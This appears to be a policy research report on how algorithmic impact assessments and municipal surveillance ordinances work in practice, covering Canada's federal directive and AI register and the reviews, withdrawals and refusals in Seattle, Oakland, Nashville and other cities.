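| Treasury Board Secretariat | 1 | Staffing pilot with a product called Knockri |
| Federal pay office | 1 | Compensation Virtual Assistant |
| Known by title only | 3 | Export compliance dashboard, ReportIn, integrity trends tool |

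A count by impact level would be more useful, because it would show how often the deputy head or the Treasury Board has had to decide. The portal's listings give the publisher and release date but not the level, and there seems to be no public tally. A search of the portal's collection for assessments would also miss at least one form, because the employment department filed its assessment of the foreign worker tool outside that collection.

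### The gap between the assessments and the register

In November 2025 the Government of Canada published its first register of AI systems, which covered more than 400 systems at 42 institutions (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The register covered about fifteen systems for each published assessment.

Most of this gap probably comes from systems that don't need an assessment, rather than from a failure to comply. The register includes research projects, proofs of concept and tools that have nothing to do with decisions about people, none of which need one. Systems from before April 2020 don't need one either unless a department changes them significantly. The register could be used to test compliance if someone marked which of its systems fall under the directive, but no such list seems to be public.

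The register also can't show much about systems that departments never documented. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* explains that officials assembled the register from existing records, including the published assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests. The government consulted the public on an improved version between January and March 2026.

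### Assessments that came after launch

Until 2023, departments could put a system into service and publish the assessment much later. Bitar and colleagues warned that the vague timing allowed institutions to delay publication "well into a system's lifecycle". The April 2023 amendments required publication before a system goes into production.

The portal lists when an assessment came out but not when the system started, so it is hard to tell how often departments were late. The assessment of ArriveCAN's proof-of-vaccination feature was probably late. The Public Health Agency released it on October 27, 2021, but travelers had been submitting vaccination records through the app since July.

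Departments must also review their assessments on a schedule after launch. The Open Government Portal and its related listings give a release date and a last-modified date for eleven assessments. Seven of the eleven last changed between November 20 and 22, 2024, although they came from four different departments. This looks more like a bulk update of the site than seven separate reassessments. The dates are weak evidence of whether departments do the reviews, since a department might review a system, find nothing to change and leave the record alone.

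### Has an assessment ever changed a project?

There seems to be no documented case in which the Canadian questionnaire ended a project, delayed one or forced a significant change, even though assessments have been mandatory for more than six years. The questionnaire may still have had an effect, since departments don't have to publish their first answers or anything about projects they abandon.

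The published forms show how a department can answer a question without committing itself to much. One covers a machine learning model that helps reduce a backlog of employment insurance recalculations by putting the most significant cases first. The department had to describe how it would limit the system to the needs it had identified. Its answer, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, begins by stressing the importance of strict adherence to the Treasury Board's guidelines and adds that compliance requires a rigorous approval process. The safeguard it cited was the same directive that required it to fill in the form.

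Enforcement is unlikely to have led to changes either. The consequences of ignoring the directive range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. Bitar and colleagues report that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action as of 2022.

### What the government's own reviews changed

The reviews of the directive have left a clearer record of change than the assessments have. The Secretariat originally had to review the directive every six months. This was too often, because the first set of amendments took more than 18 months to finalize, and the small team in charge was nearly always working on a review instead of helping departments comply. The Secretariat now reviews the directive every two years.

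The 2022 review dealt mostly with gaps in coverage. The directive did not protect federal employees, even though the government had used automated systems to shortlist candidates for executive jobs. Departments had to test their data for bias but not their models, and they didn't have to explain why they wanted to automate a decision. The 2023 amendments addressed all three problems. The Treasury Board Secretariat then assessed a staffing tool of its own, the Knockri pilot, which the Open Government Portal dates to February 2024. That system would probably have escaped review under the old scope. The amendments therefore changed who has to answer the questions, but there is no sign that the answers altered the pilot.

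The stated aim of the review that began in 2024 was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that officials were not confident departments were following the rules. They proposed that a senior official sign a report confirming compliance and send it to the Secretariat before a system goes live, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. The current guidance cites a reporting requirement with the same number as the proposed one, so the government probably adopted that requirement. The report could give the Secretariat its first regular chance to spot a missing assessment before launch, though the draft did not give the Secretariat power to block a system.

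The questionnaire has also grown. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 85 questions, 51 on risk and 34 on mitigation, compared with 106 now. The new questions cover topics such as how the model works, whether a variable could stand in for a protected characteristic such as race, and which groups the system might harm most. However, the 2024 draft removed the requirement for departments to release custom source code that the government owns, because other federal rules no longer required it.

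### What outsiders can do with a published form

The questionnaire can be useful to people outside the government even if it doesn't stop any system from being deployed. The World Privacy Forum's report describes an immigration lawyer who uses the published assessments. They would help in that field because applicants usually get a decision without seeing the software behind it, and the immigration department has published more assessments than any other department. The 2025 version of the questionnaire requires a department to describe the system's role in the decision, the criteria it applies to a client's data and the output it gives the officer. A lawyer whose client was refused a work permit can learn from these answers whether software sorted the application and what to request from the department.

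A published answer also commits the department to an account of what its tool does. If the department writes that a tool only matches records and an officer later testifies that it recommended refusals, a lawyer can cite the contradiction, even if the risk score is wrong.

However, the benefits come late. Departments must publish before launch, but the directive sets no minimum period for public comment, so outsiders who object to a system will often find out about it when it is finished. By contrast, the ACLU's model ordinance for US cities requires 21 days of online publication and then a hearing.

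Publication alone may also leave people with little power to object. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied all 409 entries in the AI register and concluded that it risks offering "visibility without contestability". They found that it favors technical descriptions over the social setting in which officials use a system, which makes AI look like reliable equipment rather than decision-making that people can dispute. This criticism applies less to the assessments, which contain far more about rights and effects on clients, but their readers have no formal way to contest the score either.

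The directive's legal status makes this harder. Mabkhout writes in the law journal *Lex Electronica* that government directives are important for guiding officials but lack truly binding legal force. Under some European and US federal rules, a missing assessment can stop a system. In Canada, a person who loses a benefit can appeal, and the department must tell them how. Winning would change that person's result, but the system could go on handling everyone else's claims.

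## Who answers the questions and how reliable the answers are

The people who want a system usually answer the questions about it, whether they work for a police department in a US city or a federal program in Canada. They know what the system is for, and a form is more likely to make them reconsider if they have to fill it in themselves. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026), in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries about the assessments that organizations write before they handle personal data. One consultant said that an organization's data protection officer should not do the assessment, because that is the job of the organization using the data. But another participant said that business staff often know too little to do it, so the officer has to help or even take over.

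The people describing the risks benefit if the system is approved, which gives them a reason to understate those risks. They probably leave things out more often than they lie, and omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to know what is missing.

### Seattle's impact reports

In Seattle, members of the public can comment on a department's impact report before the Community Surveillance Working Group, the city's advisory board, gives the council its own assessment. Southerland reports in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* that the final document on license plate readers for parking enforcement was 327 pages long, and the one for police patrols was 353. He studied the surveillance oversight ordinances in Seattle and three Bay Area cities, and he is not neutral, because he wants to end police surveillance.

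The answers took up only part of those 680 pages, which also included public comments, the use policies, and material the police supplied to show that the readers work. Still, at two minutes a page, reading both documents would take almost 23 hours, and the advocacy groups on the board do this work unpaid.

Jennifer Lee, a board member from the ACLU of Washington, told Southerland that many of the reports were full of inaccuracies, contradictions and blatant omissions. Lee is also an advocate, and Southerland doesn't list the errors, so it is hard to judge how serious they were. But few people were in a better position to notice them. Michelle Merriweather, another member and the head of the Urban League in Seattle, said that someone had to interpret the reports for people who didn't know the technology, and that Lee played an outsized role in this. She thought the process would be little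 more than a "rubber stamp" without that kind of expertise. A review that depends so heavily on one person could get much worse if she left.

The evidence that the plate readers worked was weak. For patrol cars, the police described six arrests for serious crimes but gave no dates and didn't say whether anyone was convicted. The readers were scanning about 37,000 plates a day, and six arrests can't show whether the police would have caught the same people without the readers. For parking enforcement, the police pointed to nearly $40 million in citation revenue over two years, but it was unclear how much of that came from the readers.

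The reports revealed systems that outsiders had not known about. One board member learned from the process that the city's transportation department was tracking cars and people by picking up signals from their Wi-Fi devices. The department used the data to manage traffic. Even an incomplete description from a department can give outsiders their first chance to ask about a tool.

### Who commented in Seattle

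Public comment could correct a department's account, since residents may know things about a tool's effects that the police don't. But an average of only nine members of the public commented on each of the 17 technologies Seattle reviewed. License plate readers drew 129 comments from two focus groups, five meetings and an online survey, although some people commented more than once.

| Group | Share of commenters, average per technology | Share of Seattle's population |
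|---|---|---|
| White | 48% | 64% |
| Asian | 12% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1% | 7% |

Almost no commenters were Hispanic, but the Black share of commenters was higher than the Black share of the population. These percentages are unreliable because the numbers are small (11% of nine people is one person) and more than a quarter of commenters either fall outside the four groups or did not give their race.

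In the city's own review, Seattle's chief technology officer concluded that participants were mainly white and came from neighborhoods the city did not consider at risk of too much surveillance. They were also more interested in how the tools worked and how secure the tools were than in civil liberties. Their comments therefore added little on the questions where a police department's answers were likely to be weakest. The council's hearings probably didn't make up for this, because either the chief technology officer or the department that wanted the technology generally led them.

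### Checking the answers against data

Berkeley police supported their report on body-worn cameras with a federal document citing a study in another California city, where use of force fell by 59% after officers began wearing cameras. The report didn't include a comparable analysis of Berkeley's own cameras. In their report on GPS trackers, the police described the trackers as effective for catching bike thieves but gave no numbers. On civil liberties, both reports dealt mostly with keeping the data secure, which doesn't address whether the police should collect it.

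Reviewers can do better when they get the underlying records. Oakland's police wanted to keep license plate data for two years and cited a set of emails as justification. The city's advisory board went through the emails and found that they supported a much shorter period, because officers had made most of their searches within 48 hours of collecting the data. The board also looked at each case in which the police had used the license plate readers and found only one that the readers had been instrumental in solving.

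This kind of check is unusual. Brian Hofer, who chaired the Oakland board, complained that volunteer members have no access to the raw, confidential data, so they generally can't verify what the police tell them.

### San Francisco's drafting tool

San Francisco has made the forms easier to complete. When a department's planned purchase needs a new use policy, staff of the Committee on Information Technology send the department to an online toolkit. The toolkit automatically drafts an impact report and a use policy from the department's answers, according to an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office.

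This probably saves the city's small staff a lot of time, and it makes the documents easier to compare. But one omission can affect both documents. If a department doesn't mention that a camera can record sound, the report won't cover the risk and the policy may not include a rule about it.

Someone outside the department could catch the gap while turning the draft into a final policy. Until December 2024, the ordinance required the committee to develop each use policy from the department's impact report. The Board of Supervisors then removed that requirement. The committee still advises departments, but the law now relies more on departments' own accounts.

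### Answers from vendors and language models

A department or company that buys a system often depends on the vendor for facts about it. Nine of the professionals Wairimu and colleagues interviewed said vendors carry out their own assessments. One said very large vendors give customers a ready-made assessment, which saves time because it contains much of the information customers need for their own. Another said some vendors' assessments are comprehensive and others are unacceptable. A third said vendors often keep their assessments vague on purpose, which makes it hard to hold the vendors accountable.

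Reusing a vendor's text can make sense, because the vendor knows far more than a city does about how it trained its model. But the vendor doesn't know which neighborhoods the city will put cameras in or what will happen to people whom the system flags by mistake. A customer that copies the vendor's answers can end up with a good description of the product and almost nothing about its use.

There seems to be no public study of how often people use language models to write these assessments, though many probably do by now. The nearest evidence is on tools that do part of the evaluation. *PASTA* (2026) describes a tool that checks an AI system against several policies at once, starting from a model card, a short document describing the system. It is meant for individuals and small teams who build AI without legal support, and its testers evaluated their own systems. Such a tool could help someone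 who doesn't know the law, but its results depend on what the developer discloses.

Language models also weaken a signal that reviewers have relied on. A detailed, specific answer used to suggest that somebody had spent time thinking about the question, but a model can now write one in seconds for a system that nobody has thought about.

### How professionals judge an assessment

Twelve of the 26 professionals had no explicit standard for deciding whether an assessment was good enough. Nine said they looked at whether it was complete, and nine at whether it identified risks and ways to reduce them. One privacy engineer said it is very hard to know whether the answers are accurate without testing them, and that many privacy teams lack people with auditing experience. Another participant pointed out that a good template can ensure that every box is filled in, but not that the answers are true.

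Organizations often use a short screening form to decide whether a project needs a full assessment, and someone who doesn't understand the project can screen it out by mistake. One consultant warned against broad questions such as whether a project uses personal data, because it is easy to answer no. Asking whether the project uses names or biometric data makes personal data harder to overlook.

Timing affects the answers too. Five participants said organizations mostly do the assessment as an afterthought, when the system is harder to change. Eleven said they rarely or never consult the people whose data is at stake, while five said they do.

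The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and referrals, so the counts don't show how common these practices are across companies. The participants make a living from this work, which makes their doubts about it more convincing.

### What filling in a form did to 38 students

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested whether answering questions makes people think again, using a small study in a university course on the ethics of AI. In one 80-minute online class, 38 students with some knowledge of machine learning worked in teams of three or four. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users.

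Each student team filled in one of three real questionnaires, from the Canadian government, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council or Microsoft. Half the teams assessed a realistic video chatbot that people could use for any purpose, and the rest assessed a version that interviewed job applicants. The students answered the same questions about their views before and after the exercise.

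| Rating out of 5 | Average before | Average after | Students who changed their rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about generative AI | 4.00 | 4.32 | 19 (15 up, 4 down) |
| Excitement about generative AI | 4.11 | 3.94 | 9 (2 up, 7 down) |
| Responsibility of machine learning experts for addressing harm | 4.24 | 4.50 | 20 (15 up, 5 down) |

Half the students also changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. After the exercise, more of them suggested specific ways to reduce harm instead of only naming problems.

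These shifts are modest, and the researchers did not test them for significance. If the form had no effect and each change in concern was equally likely to go either way, at least 15 of the 19 changes would be increases only about 1% of the time. The real probability is higher, because students on the same team had been talking to each other and their answers were not independent.

A bigger problem is that no group discussed the product without a form. An hour of talking about what could go wrong might have had the same effect. But the students' concerns differed by form, which suggests that the questions themselves had some influence. Five students who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and nobody who used the other forms did. Several students raised the effects on children after using the US form, the only one that asked about them. People seem to notice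 the harms that a form names, so they may overlook the ones it leaves out.

Excitement remained high, and 29 of the 38 students didn't change their excitement rating. The study measured opinions right after the exercise, so it can't show whether the students would have redesigned the chatbot or decided against launching it.

The students complained that questions were vague, that they lacked the legal knowledge to answer some of them, and that they had to make assumptions because the product existed only as a paragraph of text. The forms also worked worse for the general-purpose chatbot, since its harms depended on what people used it for. One student noticed that the Canadian form often asked whether a procedure existed without specifying what it had to involve.

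### Fairness checklists

In 2020 Michael Madaio and three colleagues at Microsoft Research studied checklists for finding and fixing unfairness in AI systems. They interviewed people who build AI, then designed a checklist with them over several rounds. They wanted to know how these practitioners already dealt with fairness, what they wanted or feared from a checklist, and how their organizations might use one. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarizes the study and stresses that no procedure can by itself resolve conflicts between values. For example, a checklist can remind a team to compare error rates between groups, but the team still has to decide how much accuracy to give up to make them equal.

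Asking practitioners what they want from a checklist doesn't show whether it changes what they build, but later research gives some idea of whether they use one. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the early studies, practitioners rarely made fairness checklists part of their daily work. By 2024, Madaio and others were finding data scientists and product managers who rewrote the items to suit their projects and built them into their existing tools. Rewriting can make a checklist more relevant, but it also lets a team drop the items it would fail.

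### Thinking again or learning what passes

People may learn which answers get a system approved, and there is some evidence of this. After a first draft, one of the students assessing the chatbot wanted to go back through the Canadian form and see which other answers would lower the score. The student may only have wanted to understand the scoring, and knowing which answers lower the score might even lead a team to add a safeguard. But the same information would be very useful to someone who wanted to change the answers without changing the system.

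Employees have stronger reasons than students to do that. Industry professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said staff are under pressure to assess systems in a way that will pass, and that bonuses often depend on meeting company goals such as getting a system certified. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model.

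Others barely engage with the forms. In 2023 researchers sat in on meetings at a technology organization that wanted all its staff to follow "responsible AI" procedures. They had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but concluded that staff resistance to using them was the more pressing problem (*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, 2025). This was only one organization, but the finding fits the privacy professionals' complaints about box-ticking.

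There is also evidence that assessments stop projects. One privacy adviser told Wairimu and colleagues that they would stop a project if all of it was high risk, and a head of privacy said that they block an activity when its risks are too high. Both review projects that other people propose. Their accounts suggest that a form works mainly by informing someone who can stop the project, and much less by changing the mind of the person who fills it in. That makes accurate answers more important, because a reviewer who relies on a misleading form may approve projects that should be stopped.

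The research so far is not enough to show how often proposers reconsider. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Interviewees may not admit that they tailor their questionnaire answers, or may not notice that they do.

A better test would be to have an independent assessor fill in the same form for the same system, then compare the two sets of answers. Another would be to check whether scores cluster just below the cut-offs that trigger stricter rules, as they should if proposers learn which answers avoid those rules. Canada publishes its results, so anyone could check this, but with a few dozen assessments spread over three cut-offs, only a very strong pattern would be detectable.

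## What city reviews led to: refusals, withdrawals, changes and approvals

The council votes after a department has written its impact report and the city's advisory board, if it has one, has commented. Councils with surveillance ordinances have approved nearly every proposal that reached them, and Nashville's is unusual in having refused two. Review seems to have had more effect before the vote, when sponsors dropped proposals that met opposition or boards added limits to a use policy.

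The table puts together the record of eight cities. "Unknown" marks figures for which there seems to be no public count.

| City | Year of law | Tools reviewed | Refused | Withdrawn | Changed | Approved | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 2017 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 possible | 30 | 0 in 2025 |
| Oakland | 2018 | Unknown | 0 known | 1 | At least 5 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Berkeley | 2018 | 4 by early 2022 | 0 | 0 known | 0 known | 4 | Unknown |
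| San Francisco | 2019 | 93 | 0 known | Unknown | Unknown | 93 | 49 |
| San Diego | 2022 | At least 54 | 1, after approving it | Unknown | Unknown | At least 54 | 24 in July 2026 |
| Nashville | 2017 | Unknown | 2 | 0 known | 2 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Somerville | Order by 2020, law later | Unknown | 0 known | 2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cambridge | 2018 | Unknown | 1 reported | 1, before the law | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

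San Francisco's figures count technologies in September 2025. San Diego's refusal is the city council's 2026 decision to withdraw its authorization of license plate readers.

### Seattle's 28 older tools

Seattle's 2017 ordinance was its second attempt to regulate surveillance technology. A 2013 law required the council's approval before a department acquired surveillance equipment, but several months after it took effect, a local activist learned that the police had not submitted any technology for approval. In 2016 the press revealed that the police had secretly bought Geofeedia, software that tracks social media posts and where people post from. Because the police skipped the review, there were no reviews under the 2013 law to judge.

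The 2017 ordinance covered more technologies and created the working group that advises the council. The city then listed 28 technologies it was already using, 19 of them in the police department. By September 2021 the council had approved eight police tools and rejected none, according to Southerland. Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025) records that all 28 technologies had completed the process by 2024 and mentions no refusals. The process took about seven years, an average of four technologies a year.

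In September 2024 the city removed 16 of the 28 tools from its list. It said it had retired some of them and regrouped the rest after reapplying its definition of surveillance, neither of which is a refusal by the council. It did not say how many fell into each group. A tool that no longer meets the definition may still be in use, but the yearly report on how surveillance affects different communities no longer covers it.

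The working group's advice on license plate readers is the best-documented test of its influence. In 2019 it asked the city to let police use the data only for criminal investigations and to cut the retention period from 90 days to 45. Patrol cars were scanning 37,000 plates a day, so the shorter period would have reduced the database from about 3.3 million scans to 1.7 million. The city's chief technology officer replied that the existing safeguards were adequate, and the council kept the 90-day period.

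The final policy allowed access only for specific criminal investigations. It is unclear whether the working group won that limit or the police had already planned it, so the table lists this as only a possible change.

Jennifer Lee, the member from the ACLU of Washington, told Southerland that the council often did not accept the group's recommendations. She couldn't say how much they influenced the council, because it doesn't have to give reasons. Seattle's ordinance also lacks the cost-benefit test included in the ACLU's model and the three Bay Area laws Southerland studied, so a council member who finds the evidence for a tool weak has no legal standard to cite.

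Little had changed by 2023. *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (Oron, 2023) reported another unanimous approval of police tools, after the chief technology officer adopted none of the working group's recommendations.

### Why Seattle dropped gunshot detection

Gunshot detection systems, such as SoundThinking's ShotSpotter, use microphones around a neighborhood to locate gunfire and alert the police. Seattle's mayor, Bruce Harrell, asked for money for such a system in 2022, but the council passed a budget without it that November (ACLU of Washington, 2022). The council refused the system through the budget, not through the surveillance ordinance. The mayor's office said it would keep asking, according to Axios' *Seattle scraps plan for gunfire detection tech* (2022).

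A year later the council approved $1.8 million for gunshot detection, street cameras and software for a "real-time crime center", which brings video and other data together for police. This time the city had to produce impact reports. In the report on gunshot detection, city staff conceded that existing research did not show it made police responses faster or better. They argued that the research was not helpful because nobody had studied the combination of tools Seattle planned to use. The Urbanist, a local news site, pointed out that Chicago and other cities had already combined the same tools.

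On May 31, 2024, Seattle's mayor dropped gunshot detection and kept the other two technologies. In the City of Seattle's *Mayor Harrell Announces Crime Prevention Technology Pilot Next Steps Following Public Input* (2024), he gave the city's more specific cost estimates as the reason. *Seattle nixed a gunshot detection system but increased surveillance* (Radoc Cabahug, 2024) attributed the decision to community pushback. *Harrell Drops ShotSpotter from Surveillance Expansion, but Privacy Concerns Remain* (Sundberg, 2024) reported both the budget explanation and the wider criticism of the product.

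The review probably made gunshot detection the easiest item to cut, but the city might have cut it for cost alone. Money was short, and the city had just published a weak case for gunshot detection, one of three tools in the package. It had also collected more than 1,000 public comments on the package, while earlier reviews had drawn an average of nine commenters per technology. Gunshot detection never reached the working group or a council vote under the ordinance.

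The council approved the cameras and the crime center software on October 8, 2024, despite the working group's concerns about them, as Sundberg reported in *Harrell's Expanded Surveillance Program Clears Hurdle in Seattle Council* (2024).

Seattle has made 31 known decisions under its ordinance, 28 on older tools and three on the 2024 package. Review changed two of the 31, or 6%, if it caused both the end of gunshot detection and the limit on access to plate data, and the known share is zero if it caused neither. Other policies may have changed without anyone tallying the changes, so the true share could be higher.

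Between January and September 2025, Seattle city staff reviewed the new technologies that departments submitted and decided that none counted as surveillance, so none needed an impact report. Departments may have stopped asking for surveillance tools, or staff may have been reading the definition of surveillance narrowly.

### Four approvals in Berkeley

Berkeley had its existing police oversight commission advise on surveillance. By early 2022 the commission had reviewed four technologies and approved all of them: body-worn cameras, license plate readers, GPS trackers, and a vehicle-mounted camera that photographs the city's streets and other infrastructure.

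Southerland found almost no public record of objections. The commission reported that it had applied the required balancing test and sent its input to the council. The only recommendation he could trace was that police keep their body cameras on except in unusual circumstances, which would have produced more recording. The resulting policy let officers record anything they thought "appropriate or valuable to document" and mute the camera if they thought sound would interfere with an investigation.

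Nothing suggests that the review changed the outcome, since no reasons are on record and no known limits were added. All four tools might have deserved approval.

### Oakland's withdrawal, bans and conditions

There is much more evidence from Oakland. The city's surveillance ordinance grew out of a fight over the Domain Awareness Center, a $10.9 million project that would have linked more than 700 cameras and other sensors across the city. In 2014, after months of protest, the council limited the center to the port and the airport and barred it from using facial recognition. This may still be the largest cutback in Oakland's record, and it came from public pressure, before the ordinance existed.

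Protesters then won a permanent advisory board, the Privacy Advisory Commission, in 2016, and the ordinance in 2018. Oakland's council has to consider the commission's recommendation before it approves a tool, but it doesn't have to follow it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of public participation in AI governance, contrasts this with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the agency in charge runs the consultation itself.

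The clearest withdrawal concerned a $75,000 grant that the Oakland Chamber of Commerce proposed for cameras on private property in Chinatown, whose footage would have gone to the police. Commission members objected in March 2020, and the proposal came back at several meetings. Its backers withdrew it after the commission indicated that it could not recommend approval, and the city put the money into street lighting instead. This is one of the few cases in which review very likely caused the result, because the minutes show that these events happened in that order.

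One of the commission's product reviews also led to a ban on a whole category of tools. In 2020, while reviewing software for crime analysis reports, members found that it included predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. They proposed banning such tools, along with biometric surveillance, which identifies people by physical traits such as the face. The council adopted both bans in January 2021. If there had been no review, the city could easily have adopted the predictive feature without noticing it.

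The claim that police now use cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers, much less than before seems to come only from a member of the public. He told the commission in February 2020 that police had used them dozens of times in 2007 and three times since the ordinance passed. He was comparing a full year with a period of under two years, and much else had changed since 2007. Fidler notes that federal courts took more than ten years to start ruling consistently that police need a warrant for these devices. A warrant requirement would also reduce their use, so the drop is weak evidence that the ordinance had an effect.

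### Requests that disappeared in Somerville and Cambridge

The other known withdrawals were in two Massachusetts cities. According to Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, the Somerville police asked for license plate readers and the video search software BriefCam, then withdrew both requests after council members pushed back on the impact reports.

The same group writes that documents show the prospect of an ordinance alone stopped a partnership between the Cambridge police and Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business. Under the ordinance that Cambridge passed in 2018, the police would have had to defend the partnership at a public council meeting.

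Restore the Fourth, which campaigned for both cities' ordinances, gives no dates, and no independent account seems to confirm either story. The Somerville claim is easier to believe because it describes a public exchange between police and a council. The Ring claim depends on the police department's motives, and a department can lose interest in a partnership for many reasons.

### Nashville's two refusals

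Fusus, a platform sold by the police supplier Axon, brings live video from public and private cameras into one police system. On December 3, 2024, Nashville's Metro Council voted on a five-year, $774,900 contract for it. The contract fell one vote short of the 21 it needed, with 20 members for, 18 against and two absent.

Nashville has required council approval for certain surveillance tools since 2017, but the police had been using Fusus for two years without it. WPLN's *After a year of uncertainty, Nashville's council rejects Fusus police surveillance tool* reported that the original contract never went to the council, although the law called for a review. The contract reached the council at the start of 2024, when the city wanted to raise its value. This suggests that ordinary spending rules, more than the surveillance law, brought Fusus to a vote.

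After public objections, the council deferred the contract in February and the city suspended its use of the platform. Mayor Freddie O'Connell proposed a renegotiated version in the fall. Just before the vote, his office added a ban on facial recognition and an option to end the contract if anyone misused the system. Dozens of local organizations still urged the council to reject the contract.

The timing may have decided the result. Supporters and opponents told reporters that Donald Trump's election victory a month earlier had made the debate more heated, according to Axios' *After Fusus loss, O'Connell continues push for police tools* (2024). Opponents feared what his administration might do with the video. Olivia Hill, a transgender council member, told her colleagues she feared police could use the system to arrest her. The margin was one vote, so any of these influences could have changed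 the outcome.

The police had used Fusus to locate patrol cars and dispatch officers as well as for video, StateScoop reported, and the mayor complained that the refusal would take away those functions too. Few other councils are known to have taken away a surveillance tool that police already relied on.

The second refusal came in 2026, when the council rejected 15 police cameras for downtown in a 20–15 vote with three abstentions, NewsChannel 5's *Metro Council reject controversial upgraded surveillance camera plan* reported. The Nashville Downtown Partnership, a private group, would have paid the $150,000 cost from a state grant. Members evidently objected to the surveillance rather than to police spending, since the same night they approved an armored rescue vehicle and two mobile posts, worth about $3.2 million together. Earlier drafts of the downtown plan had included LeoSight and Fivecast,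 two AI tools that critics said could track individuals and detect "emotions" from their online data, but an amendment removed them after a public backlash.

Even so, the refusal may not settle the matter, because state rules let the Partnership receive the grant without the city's agreement and potentially spend it on other eligible purposes.

### Refusals where no ordinance exists

Councils without an ordinance also refuse surveillance tools. Columbia, Missouri, is not on Restore the Fourth's list of places with ordinances. Its council turned down money for Fusus by 4 votes to 3 in November 2022, two years before Nashville, according to the City of Columbia's *FUSUS real-time video system*. The city held three public meetings and invited comments online before the vote.

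Gunshot detection allows a slightly broader comparison.

| City | Ordinance? | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Yes | No money in 2022, dropped in 2024 | Council, then mayor |
| Dayton | Yes | Contract ended in December 2022 | Police department |
| Cambridge | Yes | Contract ended | Council |
| Detroit | Yes | $7 million renewal in 2022 | Council, by 5 votes to 4 |
| San Francisco | Yes | Use policy approved | Board of Supervisors, unanimously |
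| Little Rock | No | Contract ended | City board, by 5 votes to 3 |
| Chicago | No | Contract not renewed in 2024 | City government |

Three of the five cities with an ordinance gave up the technology, as did both cities without one. All seven made the news, so they are not a fair sample and can't be used to compare rates reliably. But they show that a city can end a contract without a questionnaire.

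According to EFF, Little Rock made its decision after a federal grant had run out and the city faced paying $188,000 of its own money for a renewal. Detroit's vote was also about a renewal, and The Conversation's *Detroit police will request bids to replace ShotSpotter tech* reported that the police were seeking competing bids as the contract neared its end. The Cambridge case relies on a weak source, SamSearch's *Cambridge City Council Terminates ShotSpotter Contract Over Reliability and Privacy Concerns*.

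Dayton's police ended their ShotSpotter contract themselves, about a year and a half after the city passed its ordinance. They put the cost of three more years at close to $615,000 and listed their reasons as the system's data, the community's response, changes in state gun law, the budget and officers' response. In Bolts' *Why Dayton Quit ShotSpotter, a Surveillance Tool Many Cities Still Embrace*, an activist named Mateo said that local campaigning had played a role, and the department's list supports that. It is harder to say whether the ordinance did, since the department was deciding on a renewal and would have had to look at the cost anyway.

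A council considers the same question when it votes on a contract renewal as when it reviews an impact report, but the renewal has a price and a deadline. An ordinance adds most when the council would not otherwise vote, as with tools that are free, cheap, donated or paid for by a grant. This was the case with Oakland's Chinatown cameras.

### Which changes were more than wording

The table shows which of the changes on record were material, meaning that they affected the system or its use.

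| City and tool | Change | Material? |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle, plate readers on patrol cars | Officers may search the data only for specific criminal investigations | Yes, if the police had not already planned it |
| Oakland, drones | The city may buy only a drone with the capabilities the policy allows | Yes |
| Oakland, drones | The city may use only grant money for the purchase | No, it affects the budget |
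| Oakland, live-stream cameras | Police must give written notice when they use the cameras to observe protected activity | Partly, since they may still watch |
| Oakland, body cameras | Instant activation, a longer buffer and more training | Yes, but it adds recording |
| Oakland, fire safety inspections | Inspectors need consent to take photographs inside a property | Yes |
| Oakland, fire safety inspections | Clearer text on sharing data with third parties | No, wording |
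| Nashville, Fusus | No facial recognition, and the city may end the contract over misuse | Yes, but the contract failed |

"Protected activity" means conduct that the US Constitution protects, such as protest. A body camera's buffer is the video it saves from before the officer starts recording, so a longer buffer captures more.

Oakland's commission also sent a policy for the police data system Forensic Logic to a small working party in May 2020 and adopted a revised version that September. Southerland doesn't say what changed.

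About half of these changes limited what a city could do with a tool, which is better than critics of the process might expect. The drone condition is particularly well designed because a rule against buying a feature, unlike a rule against using it, doesn't depend on officers obeying it. But Oakland's drone conditions came from the commission's minutes, and the council was free to drop them.

WYSU (2026) reported that a review in Dayton found police had not fully implemented several safeguards in an impact report, including a required approval before sharing data with outside agencies.

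### What two studies of the ordinances found

Fidler and Southerland wrote the most careful studies of how the laws worked in practice. Both are now several years old.

Fidler's study covered all 14 places that had such rules by 2020. She compared each text with the ACLU's model and searched public documents for signs that officials were carrying it out. She estimated that 50 to 60% of the places had active oversight an average of two and a half years after passage. She counted seven, which is half of the 14, or 58% if the two places whose laws were too new to judge are excluded.

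She listed only Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis as having approved tools or policies, required revisions to policies and completed their annual reports. Seattle had done approvals and reports, while Cambridge, Berkeley and San Francisco had done only the reports. Of the items on her list, only revisions could show a changed decision, and just three of 14 places had required any. The four inactive places were mostly small, and she thought they might not have had anything to review.

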